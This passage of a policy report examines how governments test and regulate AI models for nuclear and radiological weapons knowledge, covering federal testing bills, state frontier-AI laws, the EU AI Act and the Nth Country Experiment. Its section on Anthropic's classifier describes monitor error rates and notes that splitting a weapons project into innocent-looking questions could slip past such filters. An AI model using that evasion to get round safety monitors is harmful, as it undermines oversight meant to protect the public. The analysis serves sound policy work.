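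Real traffic has a very different mix. Suppose people have a million conversations with a model about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that caught 95% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 95 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in 100 would be real. To make half the flags real, the error rate on harmless conversations would have to fall to about 0.01%. A test with 80 harmless prompts is far too small to measure a rate that low. The arithmetic is the same as for missile warnings, although a false flag here only wastes a reviewer's time or annoys a customer.

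By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, where nuclear weapons were in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was switched on.

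Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well on real conversations, but it gave no error rates for them and does not appear to have published any since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many dangerous conversations it misses. Anthropic built the test prompts from NNSA examples, so they probably resembled the cases the indicators describe. A competent weapons builder would instead split a project into innocent-looking questions. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a legitimate researcher's chat can be hard to tell from that of someone who wants a bomb. The published results also concern nuclear weapons and give no separate figure for radiological devices.

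The project does support one part of the case for government testing. The NNSA turned classified knowledge into something that an uncleared company could use, apparently without revealing the secrets behind it. Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA, though they have no duty to do so.

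### What presidents have ordered

In October 2023, President Biden issued the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Order 14110), the first broad federal attempt to learn what advanced models could do. It created a category of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model could qualify by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models met the definition even if their developers had added safeguards, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests.

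The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, how they protected their models and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

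Nuclear weapons received less attention in the reporting rules than in the definition. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether their models could help with biological weapons, and on software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication. The White House left nuclear and radiological weapons off that interim list. It assigned the nuclear work to the Energy Department. The department had 270 days to plan tools for detecting model outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation and other threats, and to build them if funds allowed. It also had to develop guardrails against those threats. The order did not require companies to submit their models for testing with the department's tools or give any agency the power to stop a model's release.

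The 2024 memorandum kept this division. The AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, while the NNSA handled nuclear and radiological ones. The institute soon set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which experts from the Energy Department and other agencies take part in evaluations.

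The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the idea of government testing. The plan put CAISI in charge of assessing frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological weapons, working with developers and expert agencies.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier versions in 2024 and renegotiated them. The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part, although Meta is not among the five companies. It says CAISI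 mainly tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so nuclear testing still seems to depend on the NNSA.

A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up another voluntary scheme. Companies may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the framework that the White House completed in August as a test of hacking.

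A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking will often know a lot of physics too, so the cyber benchmark may pick out many of the right models by accident. But it could miss a smaller model built for nuclear engineering.

The NNSA's explicit instruction to test models lapsed three days after that order, when Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum. The new memorandum directs the Energy Department and others to help industry make advanced AI more secure, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its classified annex may contain more, but no published presidential order now appears to direct the NNSA specifically to test AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge. The work relies on agreements, a policy plan and the NNSA's general powers. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law.

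### Two bills and a successor

Congress could require testing. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan proposed one bill to do so in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Hassan's office stressed in its announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, that the bill deals only with CBRN and cyber threats. The bill bars regulators from requiring its evaluations for any other risk.

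A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a standard evaluation for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would run it and send in the results. The office could take up to 90 days to review them, with help from the NNSA and other agencies, and could prohibit release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The office would have to explain a prohibition, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

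This bill contains the best definition of uplift among the federal proposals. The office would set a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to any covered frontier model. A company therefore could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. Textbooks, search engines and smaller AI models would count toward the baseline, which would rise as those models improved.

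The bill has the developer run the test, which is a weakness. If the evaluation used Restricted Data, most companies could not lawfully hold the correct answers, and if it did not, it would miss the same knowledge that private testing misses. The bill does not provide for classified tests. The office could demand "additional materials" for a review, which might include the model itself, and ask the NNSA to test it. Congress would do better to require NNSA testing for nuclear risks than to rely on the office to improvise it.

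The bill also doesn't expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish. Its ban on release takes effect only once the office has made a decision, though the commerce secretary could close this gap with regulations on timing. The sponsors introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died without a vote.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took nearly the opposite approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The Energy Department would have to establish a testing program within 90 days, with classified evaluations and expert red teams. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to participate and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model parameters. A developer that refused could not release the model and would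 face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The 2024 bill caps its fine at that amount but also allows up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model.

Putting the tests in the Energy Department solves much of the clearance problem, because the department already employs people with the classified knowledge the tests require. But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not mention nuclear weapons, radiological devices or the NNSA. Its list of dangers includes "weaponization" by an adversary or terrorist group, loss of control over AI, and harm to civil liberties and labour markets. The energy secretary could treat nuclear knowledge as a form of weaponisation, but could also devote most of the program to other risks.

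A stranger gap in the bill is that a developer must take part in the tests and supply what the department requests, but does not have to pass. A company that cooperated fully could release a model even after the department had found that the model explained bomb design. The department would give the company a formal report and send Congress recommendations for permanent rules within 360 days. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill grants no formal power to regulate, but predicts that the duty to provide information, backed by fines, would amount to regulation and lead to more. That is a reasonable prediction about political pressure, though a court would still consider what the statute allows.

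LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action after the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the closest successor, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training and safety tests, before a first release or after a substantial change. Developers could generally release a model only after adopting the NSA's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

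| | 2024 bill (S. 5616) | 2025 bill (S. 2938) | American AI Security Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The developer, using Commerce's design | The Energy Department | The NSA |
| Weapons named | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | None | Chemical, biological, radiological |
| Time allowed for review | 90 days | No limit | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Can the government stop a model that does badly? | Yes | No | Generally, through its recommendations |

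The 2026 column follows MeriTalk, whose list of weapons leaves out nuclear ones. If the bill's text does the same, the omission is hard to defend, because a tester would need Restricted Data for nuclear weapons far more than for radiological ones. The NSA is also an odd choice for this part of the work, since its expertise is in codes and hacking and it would have to borrow weapons scientists from the NNSA.

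A stronger bill would use the 2024 text's scope, baseline and power to block a release, and would have the Energy Department run classified tests, as in the 2025 text.

Other proposals are less developed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She is in line to chair the committee in January, which gives her plan better prospects than most. In September, senators were discussing a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is support in both parties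 for compulsory rules on frontier models, but their scope and timing probably can't be predicted under divided government.

### Staff, secrecy and delay

Critics doubt that the government has enough skilled people. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would provide no new money for a program that would have to start within 90 days. Order 14409 also relies on existing budgets. It expands the Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, which had brought in only ten people by June. Hiring from industry has also been difficult. In the spring of 2026, the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked.

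Testing AI models only for nuclear knowledge may be manageable. If five companies each released four important models a year and each test took 30 days, the NNSA would have fewer than two tests running at a time on average. A program that also covered loss of control, civil liberties and the labour market would need far more staff, which is a good reason to keep the nuclear tests separate. Few weapons scientists are also good at questioning AI models, and most of those who are already have jobs maintaining the arsenal.

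Secrecy is harder to fix. Outsiders can't check a classified test, so they can't tell whether the NNSA is too lax, too alarmed or out of date. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements between the government and AI companies did not provide for public transparency about testing. As of September 2026, the White House had also not published the testing framework it finalised in August, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

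Most of this secrecy is unnecessary. The questions and answers have to stay classified, but the number of models tested, the time each test took and the number of models that needed changes do not. The 2024 bill would have required annual reports to Congress with roughly these statistics. The NNSA could also let a second cleared laboratory repeat some tests blind and publish how often the results matched. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible".

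Companies worry most about delay. A wait of 90 days is long in an industry where rivals release new models every few months, and each major update might start another review. The benefit of waiting depends on how the company releases the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model after a bad result, but one that publishes the weights can't take them back. A nuclear weapons project would take years, so a few weeks of access to a hosted model would rarely be decisive. A sensible law would require open-weight models to pass the test before release and let hosted models go on sale while the NNSA finished its work, unless early results were alarming.

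### Companies that decline and models that nobody can recall

A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that choose to join. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. So far the large companies have mostly cooperated. They get free expertise they can't buy elsewhere, and they know the government has other ways to pressure them. The Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

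Voluntary testing also has an advantage, because a company that wants help will disclose awkward facts and supply a model without safeguards, while a company under compulsion may supply only what the law requires. Compulsion carries a security risk too, since a federal store of the most capable models' parameters would attract foreign spies, and a thief would get models without safeguards. The NNSA is better prepared than most agencies to guard the parameters, but testers should delete each model after testing unless they have a specific reason to keep it.

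These advantages are a reason to begin with agreements, but a less convincing reason to rely on them alone, since a company in a hurry or in financial trouble is most likely to skip the test. Under the present agreements, it could also take the test and ignore the result.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for government testing. The NNSA can test one without anyone's permission, and the 2024 memorandum directed it to prepare for that. But by then other people have copies. They can remove the safeguards, and their questions can't be screened by a classifier on a company's servers. A review before release would help with American developers. Both Senate bills count publishing a model as deployment, and the 2024 bill covers any large model that people in the United States can use, wherever its developer is. But a foreign company with no American business could ignore the fines. Gottheimer's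 China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but it wouldn't stop a weapons builder from running one on their own computer.

Testing a freely available model would still be useful, even though the NNSA could not recall it. If the agency found that the model solved problems that had stopped earlier amateur efforts, it could warn police and intelligence agencies. It could also tell the people who guard uranium, plutonium and strong radioactive sources that people trying to build a weapon now needed less expert help.

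## The case for legal duties on AI developers

A government test can show officials what information a model can provide, but the developer still decides how to train the model, who may use it and whether to publish its weights. Supporters of legal duties want the law to require developers to look for catastrophic risks, publish a plan for limiting them and pay a penalty if they break the plan. The laws they favour group nuclear and radiological weapons with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, because a company would manage all these risks with much the same staff and methods.

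Most large developers had already promised to do this. Supporters of a law argue that a company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, and that some companies disclose much less than others. California's legislature gave the second reason in the findings of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Supporters also argue that the danger is growing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which found growing evidence that models contribute to CBRN risks "for novices". That finding covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so it doesn't show that the evidence about nuclear weapons has grown.

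General laws have also done better politically. Three states and the European Union now have one, while none of the federal testing bills has passed.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed the first of these, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to test such a model, be able to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly on the grounds that it judged models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The objection has some force for nuclear weapons, since a modest model trained on engineering papers might contain more of the relevant knowledge than a much larger general one. The later state laws did not address it, because they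 kept the 10^26 threshold and cover only models with broad training data.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It was the first state law on catastrophic AI risk, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had predicted. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes a version aimed at events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Legislators then replaced the whole text with one similar to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

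Illinois was third, with SB 315, which passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though another law firm gives the date as 7 July.

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways, the first of which is by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

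The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Act mentions CBRN risks only in its explanatory recitals, but the 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, makes CBRN one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

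| Law | Models covered | Harm threshold | Nuclear and radiological wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | "Mass casualties" for weapons; $500 million in damage for some other harms | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
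| EU AI Act and code | Over 10^25 operations | No figure | CBRN attacks or accidents, including help with materials (in the code) |

All of these laws rely on a written safety plan, but they differ in how anyone checks it and what a breach costs.

| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2026 | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Never |
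| SB 53 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (in the code) | Outside evaluators, with exceptions (in the code) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

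The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### What a developer must do about nuclear risk

The state laws require a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased weights from theft. The developer must follow its framework and, when it releases a model, publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. California requires a description of how the company "approaches" each topic. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, requiring a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each topic.

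The main weakness of these laws is that developers set their own thresholds. SB 53 requires a company to provide any safeguard it promises, but allows it to promise very little. ARI's complaint that the law does not require a company to mitigate catastrophic risk in any way is therefore slightly too strong. A company could decide that only a model able to design a complete, working bomb poses a nuclear risk, test for that once, and still comply. No state official could then block the release, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a court to do so. Among the laws now in force, only the EU's lets a regulator restrict or withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

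A general law also lets a company spend nearly all its effort on biology and hacking. A framework that left out nuclear weapons would probably be unlawful, since the definition of catastrophic risk mentions them, but one paragraph on them might be enough to comply. The EU code is better on this point because signatories must analyse CBRN risks for every covered model.

Federal secrecy also limits what the state laws can achieve. Developers may redact information if publishing it would harm national security or break federal law, and state officials generally lack the clearances to see Restricted Data. The nuclear part of a published report is therefore likely to be the least detailed. A state can still check whether the company sent its model to the NNSA for testing and followed the advice it received. A good framework would commit the company to both, but none of the three laws requires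 that commitment.

The annual audit in Illinois could at least confirm that a company kept such a commitment. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. It compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which forces companies to disclose facts and leaves others to judge them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company has published, may have no financial interest in the company, and can't receive a fee that depends on the result. The auditor examines the company's compliance but doesn't have to test the model. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required an audit starting in 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement.

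The incident-reporting rules would probably miss most nuclear cases that matter. Suppose a model gives a man useful help with a radiological device, and police arrest him before he builds it. Nobody has been killed or injured, so the event doesn't meet any of the laws' four definitions of a critical safety incident, and the developer doesn't have to report it to the state. A nuclear explosion would qualify, but a report within 72 hours would be of little use after the explosion. Legislators could fix this by adding serious near misses to the definition, as Senator Kelly's bill does for military AI.

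Employees may be a better source of warnings. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The federal option matters for nuclear weapons because an engineer could lawfully discuss classified details with a cleared Energy Department official, but not with a state lawyer who lacks clearance.

State penalties are small by the industry's standards. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same company $600 million. The fines in California and New York also apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and hid a catastrophic incident would break the law but owe no fine under these provisions.

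### Knowledge that is already public

Nuclear weapons pose a particular problem for these laws because so much of the science is public. The three state laws exclude risks from information in a model's output if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The principle is reasonable because such information gives little or no uplift.

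Read broadly, though, the exclusion could exempt most nuclear knowledge from the law. It applies, for example, when a model summarises a declassified report from the 1950s, even if the report sits in an archive where few people would ever find it. SB 1047 had a narrower exclusion, which covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

If a model combines facts from forty papers into a design, the law is better read as covering that design, because no public source contains it in a similar form. The developer could still argue that every fact was public. The *Progressive* case left a closely related question open in 1979, and no court has decided it for AI.

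The exclusion shouldn't apply when a model corrects a mistake in someone's own plan, since no public source discusses that plan. It also covers only information, so it would not protect a developer whose AI agent ordered equipment for a user.

Restricted Data that someone leaks online usually remains classified, but because it is publicly accessible, a model that repeats it poses no catastrophic risk under state law.

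The wording rightly excludes other foundation models from public sources, so a company can't excuse a dangerous model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. This is stricter than the federal testing bill of 2024, which would have counted smaller AI models as part of the baseline.

The developer makes the first decision about what is public, usually without knowing what the government considers sensitive. A company that misjudged this could omit most nuclear knowledge from its assessments, and state officials probably wouldn't notice. Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying that the exclusion for public information doesn't cover selecting, combining or correcting such information in a way that gives substantial uplift. The EU code has no such exclusion and doesn't need one, because it directs developers to consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers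 to an attack, and a model that only repeats textbooks does not.

### A radiological device that kills three people

Harm thresholds hardly matter for a nuclear weapon, which would exceed all of them, but they can decide whether a radiological attack counts.

Suppose someone uses a model's advice to build a radiological device and sets it off in a business district, killing three people and seriously injuring 30. The casualties don't meet the state laws' threshold of more than 50 people, so the attack would qualify only if property damage exceeded $1 billion.

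| Loss | Amount | Does it count as property damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings that the city has to demolish | $500 million | Yes |
| Decontaminating the other buildings | $700 million | Probably |
| Business income lost while the district is closed | $900 million | Doubtful |
| Falls in the share prices of local companies | $2 billion | No, under express rules in California and New York |

The total is $4.1 billion, but only the first two rows are likely to count. They come to $1.2 billion, just over the threshold. If a court decided that cleaning a building is an expense rather than damage to it, the figure would drop to $500 million and the attack would fall outside the laws. That reading seems wrong, because a contaminated office is damaged in the ordinary sense and the cost of cleaning it is a natural measure of that damage. The legislatures could have prevented the argument by naming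 decontamination costs in the laws.

The attack would therefore probably count under SB 53, SB 315, and both the earlier and amended versions of New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047, the toughest of the American texts, would have covered it less clearly because its weapons clause required mass casualties, however great the damage. A prosecutor would have had to rely on a final clause covering other grave harms "of comparable severity". The EU code covers the attack however much damage it causes, because it sets no threshold for radiological attacks.

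"Counting" an attack means developers should consider it before releasing a model. The laws do not make the developer pay for the damage. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and victims would have to sue under other laws.

The $1 billion damage threshold brings radiological attacks into the state laws, but the developer has two good defences that may exclude many of them. The exclusion for public information may apply, because most information about radiological devices is open. The model must also have given expert-level assistance that materially contributed to the harm, and someone who already has a strong radioactive source may not need an expert.

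### Military AI and nuclear power plants

None of these laws governs AI in nuclear command. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, could add AI to its warning network without taking on any duty under the Act. The Act still covers a general-purpose model sold to the public, even if an army also uses it.

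The American state laws have a similar effect because they exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. If the Pentagon used a commercial model to rank nuclear strike options, state law would not require the developer to assess that use.

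South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes AI as "high-impact" if it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in certain fields, including the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities. A program that helps control a reactor or track its fuel would be an example. The operator must manage the program's risks, explain its results as far as possible and keep people in charge of it.

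These rules protect a nuclear plant from faulty AI, but they don't protect the public from an AI model that explains how to make a weapon, because such a model is not part of a nuclear facility. The two risks overlap only slightly, for instance if faulty accounting software hid a theft of nuclear material. Korea separately requires developers of very large models, above 10^26 operations, to identify and reduce risks, but the Act doesn't name weapons. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

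### Should the states be doing this?

Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a federal responsibility because the federal government makes them, classifies the knowledge behind them and employs the people who understand them. Many state leaders accept part of this argument. The National Governors Association said in November 2026 that Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator who has proposed a state AI safety law, also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

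The best reply to the argument that these duties should come from Congress is that Congress has not imposed them. The state laws require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and do not try to regulate weapons design. They also defer to federal law in several ways. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. A developer might still claim that federal law excludes the states, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that regulating the radiation safety of nuclear plants is a federal matter. That argument would be weak, since the state laws regulate AI companies and not reactors or nuclear material.

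Congress could settle the matter by overriding the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Attempts to limit or override state AI laws had produced no federal statute by early December 2026:

- In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds.
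- In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June, a draft federal bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
- On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.
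- On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), believes the administration cannot override state laws by itself. He is right about the executive order, because a president can't cancel a state law by signing an order. An agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the authority, but EPIC denies that the Federal Trade Commission has any here. Federal pressure can still work without a legal victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

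The FRONTIER Act is the most serious threat to the laws on catastrophic risk. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. The three existing laws would stay in force if "new" refers to duties that states adopt later, but the Act would override much of their content if it means any duty beyond the federal ones.

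In November, Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, so that states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones. The idea is appealing but hard to apply to nuclear risk. If a state required a report within 72 hours, and a federal rule allowed ten days but sent the classified details to the NNSA, it wouldn't be obvious which was more protective. Congress would do better to give the Energy Department the classified nuclear work and set a federal floor for published plans, audits and whistleblower rules.

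The November elections make a broad override less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress now that Democrats have won full control of six more state governments. Some Republicans also want to keep state powers. Fiefia, for example, opposes pre-emption and called three years "a lifetime in AI" in response to a proposed override of that length.

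### The cost of compliance

Companies also object to the expense of following different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging "patchwork". The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

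That figure has little bearing on catastrophic-risk laws. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, whereas SB 53 and its two successors impose their main duties on a handful of companies with more than $500 million each in revenue. Most of those companies were already writing safety frameworks.

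Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group, warned at the same event as Fiefia that states could adopt conflicting definitions, but in this area they have mostly copied one another. A company could meet nearly all its duties in the three states by writing one framework to New York's level of detail, reporting every incident within 72 hours and paying for the Illinois audit. New York and Illinois also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running their schemes. New York's fees fund a new enforcement office, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents that office as an advantage over California's law.

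The cost argument would be stronger if many more states passed such laws with different tests, or if they lowered the thresholds to cover small companies. For nuclear risk, it would be more wasteful if several states required separate weapons tests that none of them could lawfully see in full.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not name nuclear or radiological risk. The companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The word "like" suggests that these are examples, so a company could include nuclear weapons, but the accord does not require it to.

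Each signatory also promised an internal team to check its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. This goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes, and Trump called it only morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides no common test method or auditor.

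The White House may have left out nuclear weapons because it regards them as the NNSA's job. If so, the accord would have been a good place for the companies to promise, in one sentence, to submit their models to the NNSA before release.

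## The case for putting nuclear and radioactive material first

The accord may have lost little by leaving out nuclear weapons. Sceptics argue that nobody can build one without fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that an AI model can't supply it. A model that explains well-known physics does no great harm if governments guard this material well, and training the model to refuse won't help much if they don't. Rules on what models may answer also burden students, reactor engineers and the few weapons scientists who can judge what a model knows.

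OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a version of this argument. OpenAI points to "significant physical barriers", such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, and builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, also calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The claim appears in its account of a secret American experiment that came close to measuring what knowledge alone can do.

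### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts called whichever country might be next the "Nth country." That spring the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

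The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing. They had to avoid classified information, and they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions could not reveal an answer. They still needed Q clearances, because whatever they designed would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down.

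Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory put it through a hypothetical test the following April. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The physicists did not think they could design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful, without real tests.

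This result strengthens the sceptics' case considerably. Three people with a library did the design work more than half a century before language models could have helped. The experiment also produced cost estimates for the rest of the project, in which plutonium was the main expense. A typical estimate for the plants was $60 million, very roughly $600 million in today's money, and running them would have required about $10 million a year and several hundred employees.

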